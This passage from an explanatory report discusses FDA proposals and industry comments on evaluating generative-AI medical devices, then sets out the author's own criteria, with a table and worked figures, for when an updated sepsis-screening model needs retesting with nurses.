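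| Clinicians judging the device's handling of real cases | What experts think of the outputs |
| A prospective study | What users do, if the study records it |

The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study. A maker could therefore complete several of these steps without measuring whether users catch wrong outputs, unless it also ran a usability test like those in the third view.

The discussion paper also asks whether FDA could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which works for device makers, strongly supports this, arguing that a premarket study tests only one version of the model. That is a fair criticism of all premarket tests, including usability tests. But two of the proposed monitoring methods, repeating the benchmarks and having clinicians review samples of outputs, might not show what users did with a wrong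 answer. If another company supplies the model, the maker may also not know that it has changed. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate a fixed version and advance notice of changes.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. It objects to treating patient-facing functions as riskier by default, because information for a future appointment is less dangerous than advice to change a dose immediately. That distinction is reasonable, but patients may still be worse than clinicians at spotting the same wrong answer. A maker could measure this by testing both groups. The Chamber also prefers tests of specific tasks to broad claims of "competency".

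Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require. The law firm thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

### When to retest the sepsis screen

Makers therefore have no official rule for when a changed model needs retesting with users. The rule below is the author's inference from the evidence on updates and the four views, not an FDA requirement.

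The maker first runs the old and new versions on the same recorded patients and lists every difference in the estimates, flags and banners. The old version should be the one nurses used in the last test, even if several updates have followed, because small changes can add up. If each of 12 monthly updates introduced errors in 1% of the cases that were still correct, only about 89% of the originally correct cases would remain correct after a year.

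| Change | Evidence that still counts | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair with identical outputs and response times | All of it | Nothing with users |
| Wording, colour or position of the banner | Decisions about flags when no banner is present | Whether nurses notice the banner and take a new reading |
| Threshold for a flag | Understanding of the banner | Decisions at the new rate of right and wrong flags, in a shift long enough for habituation |
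| Fewer errors, with no new ones | Most of it | Usually nothing before release, but check the log for nurses becoming less careful |
| New error pattern | Understanding of the banner | Decisions on planted examples of the new errors, with both experienced and new nurses |
| New user group | The model's accuracy, if the patients are similar | The full final test with that group |
| New language model for the explanations | Understanding of fixed text | A new sample of answers, worst-case prompts and the warning's trigger, then nurses' decisions on the wrong answers found |

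Changing the alert threshold can change the nurses' task even if the model isn't retrained. Suppose a lower threshold raises the number of flags from 10 to 25 a shift, and the number of correct ones from 6 to 7. The share of flags that are correct falls from 60% to 28%. Nurses now have good reason to doubt most flags, so the old override results no longer apply.

When the model's error pattern changes, the maker can use the catch rates from the last test to predict how many errors will get past the nurses. It should retest if that number rises, as it did from 24 to 41 in the earlier example, or if the last test included no errors of the new kind. A favourable prediction is weaker evidence than a test, because nurses may not catch the new errors at the old rate.

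If the new errors are missed cases of sepsis, the 10% limit from the third view requires a test with at least 29 experienced nurses, and every one of them must examine the patient. A maker that retrains its model every month could not easily recruit that many nurses each time. It could instead release updates less often, or train each new model to avoid errors that the old one did not make.
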